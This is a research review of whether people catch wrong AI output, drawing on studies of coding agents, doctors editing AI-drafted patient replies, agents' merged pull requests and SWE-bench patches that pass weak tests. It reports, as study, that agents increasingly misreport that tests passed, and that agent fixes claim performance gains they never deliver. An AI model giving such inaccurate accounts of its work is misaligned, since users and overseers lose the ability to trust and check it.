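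Many of the misreadings are errors of meaning of the kind that matters for AAC. In one, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the reader scrolled. The code could have run without errors and still not been what the developer wanted. In 44% of the misreadings, the request left out something important, and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess.

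Misreporting is more worrying, because a user who believes that the tests have passed has less reason to check the work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent per turn, but the share that involved misreporting grew. Every recorded episode is one that somebody noticed. If agents also became better at making their work sound finished, some of the fall in objections could come from errors that users no longer noticed. We can't tell from the logs whether this happened, and Tang and colleagues deliberately exclude problems that developers fixed silently or never mentioned.

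The same limit affects the finding that agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution. An episode enters the data only if the developer objects, so mistakes that an agent fixes before anyone complains will usually not appear.

### Permission requests

Many agents ask the user for approval before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and suggests that many people click through without reading. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace most of the requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of the commands were harmless.

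When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes in words what the agent is about to do, so the user can compare it with what they had in mind, whereas a request to run a single command shows little about whether the agent has understood the task. The SWE-chat records fit this explanation. Finishing a plan and asking to begin makes up 0.1% of agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

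Approval rates also describe only the users who still want to be asked for approval. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom.

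## Experiments on whether people notice wrong output before they accept it

Usage records show how much AI output people accept, but not how much of it was wrong. An experiment can measure this if the researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong. They can plant errors among good output, or collect mistakes that a model really made, and then measure the share of these errors that people accept when checking the output. That share is *b* in the earlier formula for acceptance rate.

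### Doctors and faulty drafts

Many American patients can write to their doctor through a website called a patient portal, and some health systems use AI to draft the replies. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 such messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

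- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the same study, reports that the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

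At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but no more than nine sent any given draft unedited. So at least four doctors per draft edited it but left the error in. They may have added a greeting or softened a phrase. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would overestimate how well its doctors check.

Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If the doctors missed two thirds of those and added no errors of their own, about 15% of the messages they sent were faulty. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

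Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so nobody knows how many of these errors they would have made alone. A doctor who hadn't kept up with the vaccination guidance might have given the old advice anyway. In that case the draft matched what the doctor meant, and the mistake was factual. The misspelled medicine is easier to attribute to the draft.

Doctors also seem to rely on drafts less in real clinics. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians sent over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Fewer errors should therefore get through than in the simulation,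 although neither source shows how many remained after editing.

According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, doctors may spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would writing the reply themselves. A busy doctor then has a reason to read the next draft less carefully.

Human review sometimes works much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One possible reason for the difference is that a doctor who has just seen the patient already knows what the note should say, whereas a doctor opening a portal message sees the AI's answer before forming their own.

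### Programmers and wrong assertions

A wrong line of code can look almost identical to a right one, and there may be thousands of lines to read. Some researchers have therefore proposed that programmers check short statements of what the code should do. One kind is an assertion, a line that tests whether a result has a certain property and raises an error if it doesn't. Checking assertions only helps if programmers can tell right ones from wrong ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

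Eighty-six Python programmers each saw ten short functions, along with a description of each function and an AI-written assertion about it. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers had to assume that each function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

The errors can be subtle. In one example from the paper, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion meant to check its output compares only numbers with different values. If the list is 3 and 3, the assertion skips the pair, and it raises an error when the function correctly finds that the identical numbers are close enough.

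The programmers judged 74% of the right assertions correctly but only 49% of the wrong ones, so they let through about half of the errors. They were equally confident in both cases, about 4 out of 5.

With these figures (*a* = 74%, *b* = 51%), the earlier formula shows that such checking achieves little. If half of a tool's output is wrong, 41% of what people accept is still wrong. If 5% of the output is wrong, 3.5% of what they accept is wrong. In both cases the programmers also reject about a quarter of the right output.

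Some of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation. Explanations made no difference to accuracy overall, but people judged assertions less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones. Poor explanations also raised confidence, from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25.

The mistakes were the models' own, which makes them more realistic than planted ones. But the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer such errors, and those that remain could be harder to spot. The participants also judged the assertions in an online questionnaire, whereas at work they might have tried the code on a few lists first.

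### Insecure code and confidence in it

Security flaws are a good test of whether people notice errors, because insecure code usually runs. In the best-known experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 people an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and had another 14 work without one. Most participants were students, and all could search the internet.

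| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Put commas in a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant were more likely to believe that their answer was secure. One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message and got a version that worked but was insecure. The participant added a missing line, wrote tests to check whether the code worked, saw them pass and submitted it.

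People who trusted the assistant more tended to get worse results. On the folder task, those who wrote insecure code rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code.

The abstract calls the assisted code "significantly less secure", which is a little strong. In the analysis that pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect just missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.056). In separate analyses of each task, it never met the stricter threshold that Perry and colleagues set to account for multiple tests. This isn't surprising, since the comparison group had only 14 people.

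Programmers are still overconfident about security, several generations of assistants after Codex. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant wrote a fully secure program for either of two tasks, with or without AI, yet most were confident in their programs. On one task, three people without AI and one with it recognised that their code was insecure; on the other, five and two did. Programmers evidently also overrate insecure code that they wrote without AI. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily blame an assistant for overconfidence that programmers already had.

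### Does acceptance track performance?

If people accept wrong suggestions and reject useful ones, the acceptance rate should be a poor guide to how much a tool helps them. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 programmers, mostly students. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of several models through autocomplete or chat. They had 35 minutes to complete as many small tasks as they could. The model couldn't see the task description unless the programmer typed it in, so the description stood in for what a programmer has in mind. Hidden tests checked the finished code.

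| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Change in time per task | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds slower | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds faster | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds faster | 5.1 |

Programmers accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions a third as often as GPT-3.5's and rated it the least helpful of the three models, but it seems to have saved them nearly as much time as GPT-3.5 did. The savings are relative to an average of 400 seconds for people without AI, and the times combine autocomplete and chat.

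The comparison between the two CodeLlama models is more striking but less certain. The smaller model had a higher acceptance rate than the larger one but saved no time. Both the difference in acceptance (*p* = 0.19) and the larger model's time saving (*p* = 0.12) could easily be due to chance. None of the models significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

Retention matched the time savings better than acceptance did. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were more likely to survive for 15, 30 and 60 seconds than those from CodeLlama-7b. In GitHub's survey of Copilot users, by contrast, retention was a worse predictor than acceptance of how productive people felt. Both results could be right, because this experiment measured what people did.

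The models are from 2023 and 2024, and no experiment of this size has repeated the comparison with current models. The study also scored finished programs rather than individual suggestions, so it did not measure how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

### When someone else has to change the code

A programmer who builds on existing code may find errors that the first programmer missed. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment on this with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. A second group, who had not seen the programs before, then extended them without AI. The researchers found no systematic difference in how easily the second group could work with the AI-assisted and unassisted code.

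That is reassuring about how maintainable AI-assisted code is. It is weaker evidence about errors of meaning, because code that is tidy and easy to extend can still do the wrong thing.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) examined whether people understand their own code after an AI has helped with it. Participants built part of a website, either with an agent that wrote the code or with a chatbot that left the writing to them. They then had to extend the result without the agent. Agent users did better than chatbot users, but they did worse once the researchers controlled for performance on the first task. The paper attributes the agent users' initial advantage to a better starting point rather than a better understanding.

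That may be right, but the adjustment is risky because the agent affected how well people did on the first task. Someone who succeeded with only a chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than someone who succeeded with an agent, and stronger programmers would do better on the second task anyway.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge how long their work takes, which seems much easier to notice than a subtle error. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code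 editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%, even though the measured times came from their own reports on each task.

This trial measured time, not errors of meaning, and the quality of the finished pull requests looked similar with and without AI. The developers seem to have been careful. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced, so catching errors probably caused some of the slowdown, and a less careful group might have been faster.

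The trial shows that a survey of how productive people feel, such as GitHub's, can indicate a gain even when the work took longer.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval or range given |
|---|---|---|---|
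| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the second trial measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that would have gained most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

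METR later tried a different design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), giving everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster with one of two Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight. Participants couldn't hold back tasks because everyone was assigned the same one. But both groups had AI, so the study doesn't show how either compares with people working without it.

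### What makes errors easier to catch

Extra time doesn't guarantee a better check. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the code with that label for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which is shorter when people read closely, didn't change. The researchers had planted faults in the files but chose not to score whether anyone found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

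In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they monitored an agent's output and stepped in when needed. The experiments on assertions and security suggest treating that figure with caution, since people in both were confident despite having missed errors.

Relevant expertise can help people notice wrong output, but experts may still not think to question what is on the screen. Perry and colleagues found that people with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs on the encryption task, compared with 22% for people without it. On the database task the figures were 7% and 25%. The two groups barely differed on the other tasks. In the portal study, the doctors were all qualified to recognise a blood clot or diabetic ketoacidosis, but most still missed the errors.

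A tool could also point to the doubtful parts of its output. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of doing this with 30 programmers. Highlighting the words the model was least likely to generate gave no benefit, but highlighting the words a programmer was most likely to edit helped participants work faster and make more targeted changes.

The first result makes sense because a model can assign a low probability to each of two harmless variable names and a high probability to a wrong number. The second approach is weak in a different way, since a tool that learns from past edits which words people tend to change will learn little about errors that nobody noticed. Participants also disliked having too much highlighted.

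AI-written code reviews may draw developers' attention to the wrong issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received such reviews found a larger number of minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

A statement of what the user wanted, written before the output appears, may be the most promising way to help people notice errors. In the eye-tracking study, the labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it, some as a requirement to check the code against. Perry and colleagues found that people who gave the assistant fuller instructions tended to get more secure code, though this may be because they were better programmers.

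*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small Python functions, each with one planted bug. The reviewers reliably found textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early. When a bug broke a business-specific rule that nobody had written down for the reviewer, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. If a shop gives free delivery on orders over £50 and the code also gives it on orders of exactly £50, a reviewer, human or AI, can't tell that the code is wrong without knowing the rule. Each experiment used only five functions, but this reasoning doesn't depend on the sample size.

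None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to write down their intent before seeing the output and then counted the errors they caught. A portal study could easily do this by having a random half of its doctors write one line of advice, such as "go to the emergency department now", before opening the draft. A draft about stomach bugs would then contradict the advice already on the screen.

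### What planted errors can and cannot show

Planting an error solves the main problem with usage records, because the researchers know the output is wrong whatever the user does with it. But a high catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything also catches every error.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test that used AI models as reviewers instead of people. The researchers made 65 faulty changes to scientific code and 69 harmless ones. The full set of checks stopped 64 of the faulty changes. Of the models they compared as reviewers, the three that caught the most faults also rejected the most harmless changes. The researchers also checked the reasons for rejection, and in 44 of 46 cases the reviewer had objected to the planted fault. Experiments on people also need to include harmless changes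 and check the reasons for rejection, or they will credit people for being suspicious in general as well as for noticing errors.

The share of errors missed also depends on which errors the researchers choose. A doctor will probably spot a wildly wrong dose more often than a missing warning, because the doctor has to think of the warning to notice that it's missing. The two-thirds figure from the portal study is based on four drafts, and could have been much lower or higher if they had contained different errors.

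Errors are usually far more common in experiments than in real use. They made up 22% of the drafts in the portal study and half of the assertions. If 2% of real drafts were faulty and doctors still missed two thirds of those, about 1.3% of their messages would go out with an error. Doctors might miss a larger share because people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking, or a smaller share because a real patient is waiting for the answer. Planting a missed blood clot in a real reply would be unethical, so the share they miss is likely to remain a guess for the most dangerous errors. Planted errors also may not resemble the mistakes of a model whose training has made its wrong answers more convincing.

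Finally, the researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. Any expert can recognise a misspelled medicine or a security flaw, but nobody can tell that "I want to go home" is wrong unless somebody has recorded that the user meant the opposite. If volunteers first said each message aloud, an experimenter could remove the "not" from a few of the suggestions and count how many people selected them. AAC users who can't say the message first would need another way to record it, perhaps by choosing between pictures. They would also have to agree beforehand to use a device that has been deliberately set to get their meaning wrong sometimes.

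## Agents' pull requests: what happens after they are merged

In the experiments, researchers knew which outputs were wrong. When a maintainer merges a coding agent's pull request, usually nobody knows yet whether it contains errors, but some are found weeks later, when someone has to fix them. Public software projects record every change, so researchers can see what later happened to the code that maintainers accepted.

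### How merging became the acceptance rate

GitHub records when a contributor opens a pull request and whether anyone merges it. Human developers already used pull requests when coding agents arrived, so measuring the agents' merge rates requires no new data collection. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, treat merging as a concrete signal that reflects correctness, passing tests and fit with a project's conventions.

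Most of the research draws on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, explain how to recognise these pull requests. Branch names start with the agent's name for Codex, Copilot and Cursor, Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude as co-author. The dataset has grown to 2.7 million pull requests, but many studies use the subset of 33,596 behind the 71.5% merge rate given earlier. That subset covers projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), a rough sign of popularity.

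*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) breaks that rate down by agent, and Alam and colleagues do the same for the 8,106 bug fixes in the subset.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, bug fixes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 42.9% |
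| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| All | 33,596 | 71.5% | 65.0% |

The overall rate mostly describes Codex, which opened 65% of the pull requests. Without Codex, it falls to 51%.

### Why the merge rate doesn't rank the agents

The table isn't necessarily a ranking of quality, in part because the agents do different work. Maintainers merged 84% of changes to documentation but only 55% of those meant to improve performance. The difference in work can't explain much of the gap between Codex and Copilot, however, because the gap is just as wide for bug fixes alone.

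Who opens the pull request probably matters more. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software run faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from their user's account, and that same user did the merging in 81%, 95% and 84% of merged cases, respectively. Copilot and Devin open them from their own accounts, so someone other than the opener has to decide whether to merge. Users who merged their own agent's work did so within an hour about two thirds of the time, almost always without a written comment. They may also have discarded the agent's worse attempts before opening a pull request, which would leave those failures out of the data.

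The merge rate for agents' performance fixes also varied by project. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% merged 84%. Fixes that came with tests were no more likely to be merged than fixes without them.

Qi and colleagues describe two attempts to make the same change to a project called crewAI. The coding agent Devin first proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, put duplicate results into a model's prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved this within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

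### Rejection is a noisy signal too

Alam and colleagues read 326 of the 2,113 bug fixes that were closed without being merged. The most common reason, at 22%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Another 18% failed tests and 15% were incorrect or incomplete. About 39% had a technical fault, counting these and the few that broke the build or couldn't be deployed. Most of the others had lapsed through inactivity, addressed a problem that no longer mattered, or never received a full review.

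Of the bug fixes that had been merged or closed, 71% were merged. Excluding those that another change had made unnecessary would raise the merge rate to about 76%, even though the agents' code would be no better.

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests of all kinds. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them. Only 3% were classified as incorrect implementations, a category that includes solving the wrong problem, and in 1% the agent had failed to follow a reviewer's instructions. These two categories are the closest to errors of meaning, but the low figures don't show that such errors are rare, because a maintainer who never reads a pull request can't report that the agent misunderstood the task.

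Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. Six delivered the improvement they claimed, four delivered less and 13 brought none. An AI agent devised the test workload for most of the 23, so the results are approximate. They suggest that maintainers who reject agents' work unread will usually lose nothing but occasionally lose a real improvement.

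### What static analysis finds in merged fixes

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and maintainers merged into Python projects. They analyzed the projects before and after the merges with SonarQube, a static analysis tool that checks code against a set of rules without running it, and counted the issues that were new in the later version.

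| Agent | Merged fixes | Fixes with new issues | Average issues per fix | Most issues in one fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 0.5 | 30 |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 2.2 | 94 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 1.0 | 22 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 8.3 | 233 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 4.6 | 35 |

Cursor had by far the highest average number of issues, with 233 of its 331 issues coming from one very large fix. Without that fix, its average would be 2.5. Larger changes have more room for issues, so Cynthia and colleagues also calculated issues per thousand changed lines. The differences between agents were then no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's typical figure was still somewhat higher.

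Across all agents, about 16% of the fixes introduced at least one issue. Without a comparison with human fixes, we can't tell whether developers would have done better.

Of the 1,190 new issues, 89% were "code smells", such as repeated text, functions that are hard to follow and inputs that a function never uses. Code smells can make later work slower and mistakes more likely, but the program may still do what the user asked. They are closer to the typo in "I do not wnat to go home" than to the missing "not" in "I want to go home". Another 7% were security hotspots, places where a person should check whether the code is safe.

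SonarQube classed only 48 issues (4%) as bugs, but it gave 41 of them its highest severity rating. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of inputs, which makes a Python program raise an error when it reaches that line. SonarQube can find this because the call contradicts the function's definition.

An error of meaning needn't contradict anything in the code. As in the earlier free-delivery example, nobody can detect it without knowing what the user wanted, and SonarQube has no access to the user's request. An agent could fix the wrong bug without introducing any issues that SonarQube would report.

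### Performance fixes that nobody measured

Performance fixes are easier to check than most changes, because their purpose is clear without asking the user. The new version should run faster and otherwise behave like the old one. The old version therefore serves as a reference for what the code should do, much as a fixed sentence does in a copying task.

Few people seem to make this check. Only 11% of the performance fixes in Qi and colleagues' data included a performance test or benchmark, and reviewers asked for a measurement in 3% of the rejected ones. In a separate comparison, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median time to merge of 0.03 hours (about two minutes) for agents' performance changes and 2.65 hours for human ones. Two minutes is hardly enough to time both versions of a program, although some users may have tested the code before opening the pull request.

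In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store some audio data so that the software wouldn't recalculate it whenever the user zoomed in. The new code checks for stored data but never stores any, so the software still recalculates it every time.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers built the software as it was before and after each of 30 merged fixes. They timed both versions at three workload sizes, running each version 12 times per size. A fix passed if it made the software at least 5% faster at the largest size, by more than chance would explain, and achieved any figure claimed in its description. Eighteen fixes passed, three made the software faster but fell short of their claims, six brought no clear gain, and three made the software slower.

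The tests submitted with the fixes wouldn't have revealed this. Of the 28 cases where those tests could run on the old code, they passed in 17, so they didn't show that the fix had changed anything. In another pull request, the test allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds.

The researchers then generated their own tests to compare how the two versions behaved. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a functional change that the description didn't mention. One new search method missed an entry if the entries had arrived in descending order. A change to a permission system could deny users access they should have inherited from another role. In ten of the 14, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. These are errors of meaning, since the fixes were described as making the code faster without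 changing its behaviour.

The sample isn't representative, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes they could build and time reliably, which favoured small ones whose gains are easily lost. They also didn't re-run any human fixes, and human optimisations fail too. In older research they cite, 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations slowed the code down on at least one JavaScript engine.

### Later fixes, reverts and surviving lines

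Other researchers have followed merged code over time and compared it with human code. The results depend on what they counted.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one within 30 days. The later change had to fix something specific that the earlier one had introduced, not just edit the same file. Human annotators checked a sample against this criterion, and an LLM judge checked the rest.

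Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later change altered or removed it, and classified the purpose of that change. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked lines in 215 AIDev projects and repeated their analysis in 88 ways. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, looking for commits that introduced bugs.

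In the table, a ratio above 1 means the event was more likely for agents' code than for human code. All the ratios compare code within the same projects.

| Researchers | Event | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A later pull request fixed the change | 1.62 | 1.10 to 2.39 |
| Xia and Miller | A line changed for any reason | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Xia and Miller | A line changed to correct a fault | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
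| Xia and Miller | A revert undid the line | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |
| Rahman and colleagues | A line changed for any reason | 0.92 | not significant |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | The change introduced a bug | similar or lower | mostly not significant |

Agents' code seems to last about as long as human code overall, but two of the teams found that it needs more corrections. The absolute differences are small. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

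The figures for reverts are too uncertain to support any conclusion. Reverts are also a poor measure of errors, because projects sometimes undo sound work during a redesign. For this reason, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* does not use reverts as a main outcome.

The finding about corrections depends partly on how researchers identify corrections. Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data and got a ratio of 0.68 when they classified changes mainly by keywords in developers' messages, and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither ratio was statistically significant. Keywords can badly misclassify changes. In the group's earlier work, a search for "auth", meant to find security changes, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

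Large pull requests cause another problem. A single one contains 42% of Devin's lines in Rahman and colleagues' data. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did. For the other agents as a group, mostly Copilot, 24 of 44 analyses showed the code lasting longer than human code, and only one showed it changing sooner.

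Codex had the highest merge rate, but 5.5% of its merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, the highest share of any agent. The share was 3.5% for Copilot, which had the lowest merge rate. These figures aren't adjusted for differences between projects, so they don't prove that Codex writes worse code. Codex users may merge quickly and fix the code later, while Copilot's reviewers may ask for fixes before merging.

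Review may explain some of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller found that for every 10 percentage points more of a project's pull requests that were merged without review, later changes to agents' lines were about 6% more frequent relative to human lines. Their model also included five other project characteristics but explained only 6% of the variation, so most of it has other causes.

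Records of review are unreliable. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review, but some users will have read the code elsewhere. In crewAI, on the other hand, most agents' pull requests have a comment from a maintainer's account stating that "a crew of AI Agents" wrote the review.

### What the project history leaves out

Project histories cover work with real consequences, over much longer periods than a laboratory session. They are good evidence that merged code can fail, and they can show which kinds of change need the most repair. But code that survives for months after merging may still contain errors that nobody has noticed, so survival, like retention inside the editor, doesn't establish that the code is correct.

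The comparison with people is also imprecise because authorship is sometimes mislabeled. Xia and Miller point out that "human" commits may contain AI suggestions that left no trace, which would hide part of any difference. Rahman and colleagues report an audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents, which found that people had written about 6% of them. The AIDev pull requests in these studies also date from 2025 or earlier, so most of the results are about older agents than the ones in use now.

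The biggest gap is the absence of the user's original request. The agent often writes the pull request's description, so a description that matches the code may still not match what the user asked for. In one rejected fix that Qi and colleagues re-ran, the description was wrong even about the code, which didn't contain the improvement it described.

Many changes begin with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. Researchers could sample merged pull requests that began this way and ask the people who wrote the issues whether the result was what they wanted. The sample would need to include changes that nobody had complained about, because that is where unnoticed errors would be.

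## Rechecking benchmark solutions that passed their tests

Coding benchmarks include the user's original request, which project histories seldom do. They also include a known solution and a set of tests, so researchers can recheck an agent's patches that passed.

### From a request to a pass

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the most popular benchmark of this kind. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, explain how it scores an agent:

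1. The request is a real issue that the project's developers have already resolved.
2. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).
3. The benchmark runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and should now pass. Others passed before and should still pass.
4. If all the tests pass, the task counts as solved.

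Scoring does not directly use the developers' own fix, known as the reference patch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, if the first group of tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unfair tests or vague issues.

Passing the tests is a form of automatic acceptance, so the earlier formula for acceptance rate also describes a benchmark score, with tests in place of the user. A pass is easy to audit, unlike a user's click in an editor, because anyone with the patch can run it again.

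### A patch that passed

The Python charting library Seaborn has a function that fits a curve to a set of points. Resolving one SWE-bench issue requires making this function handle missing data. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch written by an IBM agent for this issue. The patch removes missing values from the x and y lists separately, then raises an error if the lists differ in length.

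The patch passed the benchmark's test, which used data with gaps in both x and y. Five invented points on a straight line, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 8) and (5, 10), can illustrate what the test missed.

| What is missing | x values left | y values left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values of the second point | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6, 8, 10 | correct line |
| Only the second x | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | stops with an error |
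| The second x and the fourth y | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 10 | wrong curve |

Yu and colleagues found the error in the patch with a new test of the second case. The third case is worse. It isn't in their paper but seems to follow from the patch's code. The lists have the same length, so the patch raises no error, but it pairs 3 with 4 and 4 with 6, and the user gets a wrong chart that looks fine. A correct patch would drop any point that lacks either value.

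### Adding tests and comparing behaviour

UTBoost found the seaborn error by having a language model write extra tests and running them on both the agent's patch and the reference patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case. They concluded that 26 of the 500 Verified tasks had too few tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (16%) were wrong.

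Some wrong patches had passed because the program that reads the test results sometimes treated a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Fixing the program exposed 79 such patches, 77 of which the new tests hadn't caught.

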